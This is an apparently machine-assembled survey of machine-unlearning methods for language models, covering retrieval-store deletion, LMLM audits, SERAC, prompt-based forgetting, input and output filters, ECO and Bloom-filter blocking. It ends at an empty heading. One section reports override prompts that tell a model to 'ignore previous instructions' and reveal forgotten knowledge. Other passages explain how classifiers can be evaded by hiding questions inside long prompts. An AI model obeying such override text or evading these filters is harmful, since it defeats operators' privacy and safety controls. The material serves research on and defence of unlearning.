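Data owners also have to trust the provider to carry out the deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that regulators could audit the training code, since the finished weights cannot prove that data was removed. An audit would not help with copies that people have already downloaded. FlexOlmo's weights are public, so anyone who downloaded the news expert before an opt-out can keep using it.

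None of these designs helps with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, because it has no shard to retrain and no expert to drop. Adding shards or experts means training again from the start, which unlearning was supposed to avoid.

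## Retrieval stores: deleting facts and adding instructions

A deletable expert mixes thousands of documents in its weights, so removing one document requires retraining the expert. A retrieval store keeps each document or fact as a separate entry outside the model. For each question, a search program called a retriever picks the best-matching entries, and the system adds their text to the model's input. The operator can delete or add an entry in seconds.

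Researchers use retrieval stores for unlearning in two ways. Some keep facts in the store and remove a fact by deleting its entry, which works only if the fact is not also in the model's weights. Others leave the model unchanged and add an entry instructing it to withhold something it has already learned. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list information retrieval under input/output modification, a label that fits the added instructions well.

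### Why deleting a document is often not enough

A search engine's index only points to documents, so deleting an entry removes the information from the search results, as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) differs because it adds retrieved passages to the input of a normally trained model, which has its own memory of many of the same facts.

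Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, tested a small open model, SmolLM2-360M, on a set of general-knowledge questions. It answered 52.2% of them with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and 25.4% without. If an operator deleted all of Wikipedia from the store, the model would still answer nearly half as many questions as before. Deletion works much better for documents that were not in the model's training data, such as a company's internal records.

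Even then, the store may hold other traces of the document. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems for AI agents, finds that deleting a record often leaves behind its summaries and its embeddings, the vectors that the retriever searches. Some systems only give old records a lower priority, so the right query can still bring them up. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a deleted entry can change the results of ordinary queries in ways that someone can detect even without access to the storage. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) treats removing the file as the first of five levels of deletion. Unlearning in the model's weights is the fourth, and certifying that nobody can recover the information is the last.

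### Training a model to look facts up

Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs) are meant to keep facts out of the weights from the start. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) introduced them as "Large Memory Language Models".

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of passages. A smaller model learns from this sample and marks the facts in the whole training set, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769). Together the facts form a database of 54.6 million entries.
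2. The researchers insert a database lookup into the text before each value. A sentence then reads: "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769."
3. The model learns to predict this text, including the entity and relation in each lookup, but the loss skips the value that the lookup returns.
4. When the finished model writes a lookup, the system compares it with the database entries and inserts the value from the closest one. If no entry has a similarity of at least 0.6, the lookup returns "unknown".

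The loss counts every token as usual except these values and the marker that closes each lookup. It still counts the second date in the Napoleon sentence, but the model can predict that date by copying the first. Since the model can copy any fact this way instead of memorising each one separately, training does much less to store the date in the weights.

Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues published in July 2026, replaces the format of entity, relation and value with short pieces of text of any form. When the model is about to state a fact, it outputs a special marker, and the system searches the store using the model's internal vector at that position. To make these vectors useful for searching, training adds a second loss, with a weight of 0.25, that pulls each vector towards that of a question the fact would answer and away from those of other questions. The store has about 240 million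 entries from Wikipedia alone, or 2.2 billion with web pages added.

These models are very small. The LMLMs that Zhao and colleagues pretrained have 124 million to 382 million parameters, and Co-LMLM comes in two sizes, with 135 million and 360 million. Llama 2 7B is about 18 times as large as the largest of them.

### What is left in the weights

Both groups switched the store off to see how much the models knew without it. The ordinary models in this table have the same size and design but were trained without lookups.

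| Model and test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM 382M, correct claims in biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| LMLM 382M, completing factual statements | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Co-LMLM 360M, correct claims in biographies | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| Co-LMLM 360M, completing factual statements | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Co-LMLM 360M, general-knowledge questions | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |

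The store clearly supplies many of the right answers, but the weights still hold a fair amount of knowledge. Without its store, Co-LMLM wrote biographies with a higher share of correct claims than the ordinary model's. Some of the right answers it gives without the store are probably guesses. For example, one statement to complete says that a man born in 1968 "is an Indian", and the expected answer is "actor". The test also accepts the right word anywhere among the first five. Still, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

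Some facts get into the weights because the system fails to mark them, so the model trains on them as on any other text. Feldman and colleagues checked the start of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that their system had missed 19 of 723 facts. If the same share held for all of Wikipedia, several million facts would have gone unmarked. They also count it as a leak into the weights when a question written for the second loss revealed a fact that came later in the article.

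The marking covers only some kinds of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues limit their database to single facts about entities, such as a person's birthplace or occupation. Co-LMLM allows looser wording but still stores short factual snippets. The rest of the text still counts toward the training loss, so either kind of model can memorise a striking sentence or pick up an author's style. Deleting entries would therefore do little to stop a model from reproducing passages from a novel.

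### Deletion on TOFU

Both groups tested deletion by trying to make a model forget 5% of TOFU, or ten of its 200 invented authors. Zhao and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model with about a billion parameters. They briefly trained it on marked Wikipedia text to teach it to use lookups, then fine-tuned it on a marked version of TOFU. Finally, they deleted the ten authors' entries. Feldman and colleagues did the same with the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM.

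In both tests, forget quality was above 0.05, so the statistical test didn't detect a difference from the retrained model, and model utility did not fall. None of the four weight-changing methods in the original TOFU tests achieved both results. Deletion also needed no further training or retain set. NPO, a well-known weight-changing method, damaged the models' knowledge of the retained authors in both comparisons.

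The forget quality scores are less impressive than they look, because Zhao and colleagues computed them from answer probabilities that leave out the looked-up values. They warn that their probability-based scores are not directly comparable with those of other methods. Their text-overlap scores are comparable, and they also show that the retained knowledge survived.

TOFU also suits this approach unusually well, because Llama couldn't have learned about the invented authors in pretraining and GPT-4o had marked the facts in all 4,000 questions and answers. The Llama test still suggests that a developer could add lookups to an existing model and later delete facts learned in fine-tuning, but this would not help with facts the model had already learned without lookups.

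### An audit of 12,228 deletions

A single score for a whole forget set can't show where a surviving answer came from. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, therefore tested one fact at a time under three conditions:

- **Store intact:** the fact is in the store and retrieval is on.
- **Fact deleted:** the researchers have removed the fact, including any entries that state it under other names, but retrieval is still on.
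- **Fact deleted, retrieval off:** the model has to answer without the store.

If the model answers correctly with retrieval off, the answer comes from its weights. If it answers correctly only with retrieval on, another entry in the store must have supplied the answer.

Raeesi and Roed used the released 382-million-parameter LMLM with 13 databases. Zhao and colleagues had released one of these, and Raeesi and Roed built the other twelve, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. They tested 2,038 facts and asked about each in six ways, for a total of 12,228 deletions.

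Before deletion, a lookup for the capital of the United States can find the entry (United States, Capital, Washington, D.C.), and the model can copy the answer from it. After deletion, the result depends on the neighbouring entries. One version of the countries database also contains (Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.). This entry doesn't count as another name for the deleted one, so it stays in the store. The lookup finds it, and the model still answers "Washington, D.C."

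Another version has no such paraphrase but does contain (United States, Largest City, New York City). In that version, the model wrongly answers "New York City", which shows how easily a lookup can return a related fact instead. With retrieval off, the model gave none of the deleted answers to direct questions about countries in either version, so the surviving answer about the capital came from the store.

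Over all 12,228 deletions, the model returned the deleted answer from its weights 0.11% of the time, or 14 times in total. With retrieval on, many more answers survived:

| Store | Right answers, store intact | Answers that survived deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
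| Near misses added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Paraphrases added | about 33% | 13.6% |

The last column understates the problem because the model was wrong more often than right even with the store intact. In the three stores with paraphrases, it gave about two-fifths as many right answers after deletion as before. One of these stores, on politicians, also lowers the average because the model could answer almost nothing from it even before deletion. Without that store, about 20% of answers survived. For direct questions about countries, 46% did.

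However, a search setting probably made survival more common. When no entry reached the similarity threshold of 0.6, the audit's system returned the closest one anyway, instead of "unknown". A stricter setting might have blocked many of these answers, but Raeesi and Roed left testing this for later work. The wording of the question made less difference, with survival ranging from 6.1% for fill-in-the-blank sentences to 9.9% for direct questions.

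The low figure for the released database, four surviving answers out of 600, is based on only 100 of its 54.6 million entries. The databases with added paraphrases are artificial and contain at most a few hundred facts each, so nobody yet knows how often a large real store would have a paraphrase in the wrong place.

It's debatable whether the system has failed if it can still name the capital. If the request was to delete one record, the operator did so, and a model retrained without that record could also have learned the answer from the paraphrase. But if the request was to forget the fact, the operator has to find every entry that implies it. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting any entry whose embedding is close enough to that of the deleted entry. This would catch more paraphrases, but it could easily delete the entry for the largest city too.

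The 0.11% figure was measured with retrieval off, when lookups returned "unknown" and the model wrote its answer after that word. This is a good test of what users would see after a failed lookup, but a weaker test of what someone with the weights could extract by other means. An LMLM of the same size and design completed 38.5% of factual statements with its database off, and lucky guesses seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two figures.

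### SERAC: a second model for edited topics

If a fact is already in a model's weights, an operator can't remove it by deleting it from a store, but can use a store to override the model's answer. SERAC, introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), does this by passing some questions to a different model. It is mainly meant to correct or change a model's answers, but an operator could also use it to replace an answer with "I don't know".

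SERAC leaves the base model unchanged and adds three parts. The edit memory is a list of examples of the new behaviour. The scope classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. The counterfactual model takes an edit and the input together and writes an answer that follows the edit. Writing z* for the edit with the highest probability, the system's answer to an input x is

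h(z*, x) if the classifier places x within the scope of z*, and f(x) otherwise,

where h is the counterfactual model and f is the base model.

Suppose the memory contains two edits, which set the answers to "Where does Ana Silva live?" and "Where does Ana Silva work?" to "I don't know". If someone asks for Ana Silva's address, the classifier might give the first edit a probability of 0.93 and the second 0.20. SERAC would then pass the question and the first edit to the counterfactual model, which should answer that it doesn't know. A question about the capital of Peru would match neither edit and go to the base model.

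This works much like the gates described earlier, except that a separate model writes the answer, so the base model's knowledge of Ana Silva can't leak into it. The counterfactual model must itself lack that knowledge, though, and be good enough to give sensible answers. If the classifier misses an indirect question, such as one about who lives at a certain address, the base model answers with its knowledge intact.

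### Asking a closed model to keep a secret

Retrieval can also add an instruction to the prompt of a model that knows the secret. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) develops this method for closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, whose weights outsiders can't change. The retriever adds an instruction only when it seems relevant to the question, whereas a fixed system prompt would have to include all the instructions every time.

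Each entry pairs a description of the topic with an instruction not to discuss it. To make a model forget Harry Potter, the operator first has another model write an instruction that forbids any content about the books, including their characters, plots and places, and checks that the instruction works. The operator then asks the model that is supposed to forget for five descriptions of Harry Potter, each from a different angle, and attaches the instruction to each one. The descriptions help the retriever recognise related questions.

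Both parts are necessary. Wang and colleagues tested each alone on Llama 2 7B, averaging over concepts and individual training texts:

| Entry | Retriever found it | Model withheld the information |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Instruction only | 19.4% | 22.5% |
| Both | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The main test covered 100 topics from Wikipedia, with five questions about each. GPT-4o judged whether the answers achieved forgetting. The success rate was 99.2% for GPT-4o, 99.5% for Gemini and 99.8% for Llama 2 7B. Rewording the questions lowered the rates only slightly, to 97.1% for Llama and at least 99% for the other two. Preparing entries for five topics took about a minute, while gradient ascent took well over an hour and succeeded on only 35.9% of questions. Llama's MMLU score hardly changed.

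Wang and colleagues also ran a membership inference test, which is meant to identify training texts by the probability the model assigns them. For concept unlearning in Llama, the test identified 4.1% of the forgotten material before unlearning and 1.3% after, at a setting where guessing would identify 1%. The weights were identical both times, so a method can look almost perfect on this test without removing anything from the model.

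The success rates depend on the retriever. The main experiments used GPT-4o, which found the right entry every time. Two dedicated retrieval systems found it 98.2% and 97.6% of the time, and their misses came from questions that didn't name the concept. In a test with RAGFlow, an open-source retrieval system, the retriever found the entry for 96.2% of questions and the model withheld the information for 95.3%. Very long prompts made the right entry harder to find.

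Even when the retriever finds the entry, a user can write a prompt that overrides the instruction. Forgetting success rates stayed above 87% under common jailbreak prompts, but prompts written against this method lowered them further. These prompts told Llama to ignore previous instructions and output everything it knew about the topic. Forgetting success on concepts fell to 83.5% when the attacker knew nothing about the stored entry, 65.9% when the attacker knew 40% of it, and 20.2% when the attacker knew all of it. Wang and colleagues consider full exposure unlikely because providers would restrict access to the entries. But their method generates the instructions with a simple published prompt, so an attacker could probably guess much of one.

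The method is especially awkward for private data. To make the model forget a training text, the operator puts that text in the store, because an exact copy is the best match. The paper's example entry contains a person's street address and email address, followed by a request to keep them secret. Whenever a question matches the entry, the system sends both addresses to the model. Wang and colleagues criticise a rival method for having to store sensitive examples, but their own method also stores them in this case.

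They acknowledge the main limitation, that the model still has the knowledge, and present the method as an addition to other kinds of unlearning. In their threat model, users can reach the model only through the retrieval system. That may be true of a company's own chatbot, but another customer of the same closed model could ask it about Harry Potter without any of these entries in place.

### Two different guarantees

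Deletion and added instructions fail in opposite ways:

| | Deleting a fact | Adding an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in the weights | Absent, if training worked as intended | Still there |
| When retrieval finds nothing | The model has no answer to copy | The model answers from its weights |
| When someone gets the weights alone | They lack what only the store held | They have everything the model knew |
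| What the operator must keep | Nothing about the fact | A description of it, or the text itself |

Deleting an entry and all its copies guarantees that the entry can no longer supply an answer. If the fact was never in the weights and no other entry implies it, the system has lost the fact. This guarantee is weaker than exact unlearning, because an LMLM's weights were trained on the sentence around the deleted value and on the copy of the value that follows the lookup. The evidence that the weights kept little of the fact comes from tests on small models.

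An added instruction is guaranteed only to appear in the prompt when the retriever finds it. Whether the model obeys has to be tested, and anyone who gets past the instruction can still reach the knowledge. But if the model learned the fact during training, deleting an entry from the store does not change the weights either, so an operator who cannot change them can only override the answer.

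## Changing the input: prompts, input filters and corrupted embeddings

An operator can most easily override a model's answers with a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation. The operator can also add examples to the prompt, block certain questions, or corrupt a question's embeddings before the model processes them. The prompt methods work only if the model follows the prompt, and blocking and corruption work only if a classifier identifies the right questions.

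### Telling a model that it knows nothing

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, tested a prompt which tells the model that it "knows absolutely nothing" about a subject and must answer related questions incorrectly. The results varied a lot between models:

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
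| Zephyr-7B | 64.2%, 63.2% | 58.9%, 57.8% |
| Yi-34B | 76.2%, 43.0% | 72.8%, 61.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (141B) | 77.3%, 56.4% | 73.9%, 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (236B) | 76.5%, 54.4% | 74.7%, 71.2% |

Zephyr hardly followed the instruction. Its accuracy even rose, from 58.1% to 61.5%, on a set of economics questions it was supposed to get wrong. The larger models followed the instruction better but also lost accuracy on MMLU. Part of that loss may have come from following the instruction, since MMLU includes some questions on biology and computer security.

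The instruction also contradicts itself. A model that knew nothing would guess right on a quarter of four-option questions. A model that is always wrong has to work out the right answer and avoid it. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use the wrong answers to narrow down the right one.

Some researchers tell the model to forget everything after a certain date, to test whether it can forecast events it may already have read about. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such prompts on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The prompts worked on about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who the US president is, and on 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning has changed, such as "TikTok". The second figure is generous because any shift towards the older meaning counted as a success.

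The prompts worked on only 19.2% of questions about the consequences of a forgotten event. One such question sets the cutoff at 2018 and asks when the Tokyo Olympics were held. A model with no knowledge of the pandemic should give the scheduled year, 2020, rather than 2021. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of these questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%. This kind of forgetting takes more ability because the model has to work out what follows from the event it is supposed not to know about.

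Models with better reasoning still can't reliably pretend not to know something. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models, three of them reasoning models, on 470 forecasting questions. Even when prompted to feign ignorance, the models forecast better on events from before their real training cutoff than on events after it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) cites evidence that models which remember events better often leak more of them. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reduces the leaks with prompts that use the model's own recall, but warns that this "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

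A prompt also stops working once someone removes it. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the effect permanent by training added weights until the model behaves without the prompt as it did with it. The paper tests this on five kinds of task, including suppressing knowledge. However, the prompted model is the teacher, so the trained model will tend to reveal any knowledge the prompt failed to suppress.

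### In-context unlearning

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use the prompt for something narrower. They try to cancel the effect of a few training examples on a model fine-tuned to classify text. Their illustration is a model that scores people from their financial records. Alice asks for her record to be deleted, so the prompt begins with that record and a wrong label, followed by other people's records with the right labels:

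| Record in the prompt | Label in training | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, net worth 30K | Positive | Neutral |
| Bob, net worth 6K | Neutral | Neutral |
| Eve, net worth −10K | Negative | Negative |
| The record to be scored | – | Left for the model to fill in |

Training on Alice's record made the model unusually confident about it. The wrong label lowers that confidence, and the correct examples stop it from falling too far. The goal is to match the confidence of a model that never saw the record. That model may well still answer "positive".

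To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on random subsets of the data, so only some had seen a given example. They then checked whether they could use the confidence scores to distinguish a model that had unlearned the example from one that had never seen it. With perfect unlearning, the detection rate would be 1% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in-context unlearning came closer to that 1% detection rate than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons, and its accuracy on new text hardly changed as the number of deletions rose to 20.

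The method failed when the prompt gave the forgotten example its correct label, and it worked much less well when the prompt flipped another example's label instead. Four or six correctly labeled examples worked best. With only two, the flipped label lowered the model's confidence so much that forgotten examples were easier to detect than without unlearning.

Classification suits this method because there are only a few possible labels and the answer is usually a single token, so it is clear what a wrong label is and how far it should shift the model's prediction. A biography or a chapter of a novel has no opposite to put in the prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the method on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by replacing each forgotten answer with a random one from the dataset. With ten deletions, the detection rate fell from 2.47% to 1.40%, but accuracy also fell, from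 72.2% to 60.3%. They leave open whether the method can work for free text.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) argues that flipping labels tests a model's ability to classify rather than its knowledge, and that producing a wrong answer isn't forgetting. This objection is fair for facts but less so for Alice's case, where the aim was only to correct slight overconfidence. The paper's alternative, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes the model once to recognise a pair of markers, which an operator can then put around whatever the model should treat as forgotten.

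In-context unlearning also scales badly, because every deletion makes the prompt longer. Every query also includes the forgotten records, and someone might extract them. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest using it as a stopgap until the developer can update or retrain the model.

### Filters that accumulate requests

An operator can block certain questions without changing the model. *CURaTE* (2026) stores an embedding of each forgetting request as soon as it arrives, compares every new prompt with the stored embeddings, and declines to answer if the closest match is too similar. Adding a request requires no training and can't damage the model, but a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged gets no answer.

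Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, add a second check that uses written rules.

1. An embedding model turns each forgotten example into a vector, and a clustering program groups similar ones.
2. The language model reads a sample from each group and writes one rule describing it. One rule for WMDP covers requests for instructions on making hazardous chemical or biological agents.
3. The operator stores the rule with the group's average vector and can delete the examples.
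4. When a question comes in, the system measures its distance from the nearest average. If the distance is above a threshold, the model answers as usual.
5. If the question is close enough, the language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether any of them applies. If one does, the system refuses.

A new request only adds rules to the list, and the operator can reverse a request by deleting its rules. Pan and Wang compared ICCU with a filter that simply asks a language model whether to block each question. With Llama 3 8B, the two refused these shares of questions:

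| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted filter | 39.5% | 63.7% | 32.8% | 14.5% |
| ICCU | 96.8% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.1% |

The prompted filter is a weak baseline. Its prompt mentions "topics such as biology and computer science" but not chemistry, then asks whether the question would suit a college exam. A classifier trained on TOFU did better than ICCU on that benchmark. With 20 authors to forget, it refused every question about them and none about the others, while ICCU refused 92.5% and 0.6%. ICCU did better when Pan and Wang translated the questions, because its embedding model handles many languages. It caught 93.8% of the questions it should have refused in French and 94.5% in Russian, while the trained classifier caught 49.2% and 11.3%.

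On its own, the distance check refused 98% to 99% of the WMDP questions and 5.0% of the MMLU questions. Adding the rules lowered the MMLU figure to 3.1% but raised the share of missed chemistry questions from 0.7% to 6.6%. Whether adding the rules is worthwhile depends on what the operator is trying to hide.

Pan and Wang also made 20 requests in a row, each to forget five TOFU authors. Refusal rates for earlier requests changed by at most two percentage points as later ones came in, while needless refusals rose from 2% to a maximum of 5%. By the end the system held 400 rules, four per author. Pan and Wang call the method privacy-friendly because the original examples can be deleted, but a rule that singles out a private person probably has to describe that person.

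In a version that uses one call instead of two, the model produces its verdict and an ordinary answer together, and the software shows a refusal if the verdict is a match. The model may therefore write out the information it is meant to forget before the software discards it. On Qwen3-14B, this version refused 91.1% of biology questions and 88.8% of cybersecurity questions, compared with 96.0% and 94.3% for the two-call version. Pan and Wang acknowledge that the knowledge stays in the weights in both versions.

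### ECO: damaging the question

A model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, which the model's operator can change. Qiu and colleagues describe SPUL, a method that learns a few extra vectors and attaches them to selected queries. Liu and colleagues instead corrupt the embeddings of the user's own words, a method they call embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO).

1. **Classify the prompt.** A small language model, fine-tuned on examples from the forget and retain sets, estimates the probability p that the prompt concerns forgotten material.
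2. **Apply a threshold.** The operator chooses a threshold for p that gives few misses and few false alarms on a separate set of examples. If p is below it, the prompt goes to the model unchanged.
3. **Corrupt the embeddings.** If p reaches the threshold, ECO disturbs the first number in each token's embedding, for instance by adding random noise, and leaves the others as they were. The model then answers the damaged prompt.

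A single number σ sets the strength of the disturbance. To choose it, Liu and colleagues estimate how a retrained model would score on some measure and look for the σ that brings the original model closest to that score. Write d(σ) for the remaining gap. Each step tries a slightly stronger and a slightly weaker disturbance and updates σ by

σ_new = σ − η · [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ,

where μ is the size of the trial change and η controls the size of the step. Suppose the target is the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. With μ at 0.5, the stronger disturbance gives 40% accuracy and the weaker one 50%, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.25. The fraction is −0.1, and with η at 10, σ rises by 1. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it avoids the expensive gradient calculations of ordinary training.

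Liu and colleagues also offer a more cautious way to set the threshold, called conformal prediction, which starts from an error rate that the operator is willing to accept. In their example, an error rate of 5% gives a cut-off of 0.93, and ECO treats a prompt as forgotten material whenever 1 − p is at most 0.93, where p is the classifier's probability that the prompt concerns that material. ECO therefore corrupts a prompt with p = 0.18, even though the classifier rates it as probably harmless.

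### Weak unlearning

Liu and colleagues aim for weak unlearning, in which the system's outputs resemble those of a model retrained without the forgotten data, while the weights may differ completely. They avoid simply showing a refusal when the classifier flags a prompt, because the retrained model would be very unlikely to refuse.

In practice, Liu and colleagues require only that the unlearned and retrained models have about the same average scores on chosen measures, compared separately on the forget set, the retain set and general tasks. Two models can have equal averages and still give quite different replies. The retrained model's score is also often an estimate. On WMDP, Liu and colleagues aim for the score that random guessing would give, but a model trained without the hazardous texts could still work out some answers from ordinary biology.

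ECO does extremely well by these measures. On TOFU, a version that sets some embedding entries to zero gave Llama 2 7B a forget quality of 0.92 for two authors, 0.87 for ten and 0.99 for twenty. Model utility didn't fall, because the classifier produced no false positives. Not all of the figures fit Liu and colleagues' description of ECO as insensitive to the kind of corruption. In one comparison, adding noise to the first few entries gave a forget quality of 0.77 for two authors but only 0.008 for twenty, although they hadn't tuned the strength of the noise for each case.

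On WMDP, ECO lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy to between 24.4% and 26.5% in the three subjects and left MMLU at 58.9%. Liu and colleagues tuned σ on this model alone, using 100 questions written by GPT-4. The same value then worked on 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters. On DeepSeek-V2, the largest, accuracy was between 23.2% and 27.0%. Setting up ECO therefore takes no more work for a larger model, which is an advantage over fine-tuning. Running the classifier usually added no more than about 20 milliseconds per query.

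To test ECO on copyrighted text, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on the first Harry Potter book and on BBC news articles until it could reproduce them. They averaged four measures of how closely its output matched the originals and compared this average with that of the model before fine-tuning. ECO reduced the difference from 74.7 to 2.1 points for the book and from 71.2 to 1.5 for the articles. But the news test is narrow because both the prompts and the classifier's training examples were article titles. It doesn't show what would happen if someone pasted in an opening paragraph and asked for the rest.

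### What the classifier had learned

All of these results depend on the classifier. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) re-tested the first version of ECO and found that its WMDP classifier relied on the topic line that the testing software puts before each question. Many of the harmless questions came from topics with "college" in the name and the WMDP questions didn't, so the classifier could separate the two without using the questions themselves. When the line was removed, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing.

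Liu and colleagues accepted the criticism. They generated 3,000 new practice problems from WMDP's training texts and trained a new classifier without the topic line. Their revised paper reports that it missed 4% of unseen WMDP questions and raised false alarms on 1% of questions from general benchmarks. The classifier depends on good examples. With 100 example questions each for biology and cybersecurity but only two for chemistry, it missed 27% of WMDP questions. Conformal prediction lowered this to 13% but increased false alarms on the retain questions from 1.6% to 10.2%.

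Thaker and colleagues got more modest results from a filter. They trained a classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. The filter cut the language model's accuracy on biology from 63.7% to 31.7%, but its accuracy on cybersecurity only fell from 44.0% to 39.8%, and its accuracy on MMLU fell by four points. When they trained the classifier on WMDP's articles instead of its questions, the classifier did no better than chance. This matters in practice because an operator usually starts with documents to forget, not a list of the questions people will ask.

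TOFU has the opposite problem of being too easy for a filter. Its forget set contains the same questions as the test, and Thaker and colleagues showed that a plain search for the authors' names catches at least 99.7% of the questions and answers. Perfect scores from a classifier trained on those questions are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle real users' prompts. Liu and colleagues also tested their TOFU classifier on harder wordings written by people. It missed 1.5% of rephrased prompts and 7.5% of those with jailbreak-like text added. Training on machine-written variations reduced the second figure to 1.75%.

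A prompt can also cover forgotten and retained material at once. Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions in one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A retrained model got the first wrong and the second right. ECO has to make one decision for the whole prompt. In one example it let the prompt through, and the model named both authors. More often it treated the prompt as being about forgotten material, and the answers about retained authors got much worse.

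### Where the guarantee stops

As with gates, if ECO or a filter misses a prompt, the model gives its original answer. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most interventions can be mistakes. A system prompt applies to every question, but the model may not follow it.

When a classifier catches a prompt, blocking it prevents leaks more reliably than corrupting it, because a system that refuses without running the model can't leak the model's knowledge. ECO corrupts the prompt instead, so that the model behaves like a retrained one, and only testing shows that the corrupted prompts don't elicit the right answer.

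These methods also require the operator to control what reaches the model. Liu and colleagues point out that a classifier may read only the first or last part of a long prompt, so a user could hide a question in the middle of harmless text. Checking the prompt in overlapping pieces would fix this, but someone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier. A company that rents a model through a text interface can write prompts and filter questions, but it can't corrupt embeddings unless the provider accepts them as input. Its precautions also cover only its own product.

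## Changing the output: filters and adjusted token probabilities

An input filter has to predict from a question whether the answer will contain forgotten material. An output filter reads the answer itself, so it can catch a leak even when the question looked harmless. Other methods adjust the logits before the text is generated, so that the model is less likely to choose the forgotten words.

### Filters on finished text

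The simplest output filter searches each reply for forbidden words and, if it finds one, shows a stock answer such as "I'm not sure". A list containing "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" will block most answers about Harry Potter, but it will also block a news report about a theme park that mentions Hogwarts and miss a plot summary that avoids the listed words. A classifier, or a language model that judges each reply, can recognise the summary, but like the input classifiers, it still blocks some harmless text and misses some forbidden text. These filters also work best on a complete reply, so the operator has to delay the answer or risk withdrawing text the user has already read.

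In copyright cases, it is unclear what a classifier should catch. US courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and Bogen and colleagues point out that no program can compute this. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with some works but not others, and a filter that catches copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of another. The strongest guarantees cover word-for-word copying because it is much easier to define.

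A filter against copying compares the output with a stored collection of texts. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that discards a copied reply and runs the model again. If the model assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage, every new attempt may reproduce it, and the user gets no answer. A filter that checks only whether the whole reply matches a stored text also misses a reply that copies a few sentences and then diverges from the source.

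### Blocking sequences with a Bloom filter

Ippolito and colleagues therefore designed MemFree, which checks the text while the model is writing it. Before adding a token, their version looks up the ten-token sequence that ends with it. If that sequence is on the list, the system sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. Each proposed token needs only one lookup, because the system has already checked the earlier text.

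The list can be enormous. The Pile, the public training set in these experiments, contains about 800 gigabytes of text. A Bloom filter makes lookups efficient by marking a few bits for each sequence instead of storing the sequence itself. It starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. To add a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions. Each one gives an apparently random position in the row, and the program writes a 1 there. To look up a sequence, the program computes its positions again. If any of them holds a 0, the sequence is not on the list. If they all hold a 1, it probably is, though other sequences may have set those bits by chance.

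For a row of m bits, n stored sequences and k hash functions, the chance of a false alarm is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

A Bloom filter with ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. Each sequence takes ten bits regardless of its length, whereas ten tokens of English stored as plain text would take roughly 400. Ippolito and colleagues needed 1.6 gigabytes to store the repeated ten-token sequences in the Pile. Storing all ten-token sequences would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

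A Bloom filter can raise false alarms but never misses a sequence that is in it, so MemFree guarantees that no listed sequence will appear verbatim. The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted sequences. In their experiments, Ippolito and colleagues listed only sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, because models mostly memorise repeated text. A private letter that occurs once could therefore still be reproduced in full. The model may also copy nine tokens, change the tenth and copy nine more.

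### Near copies

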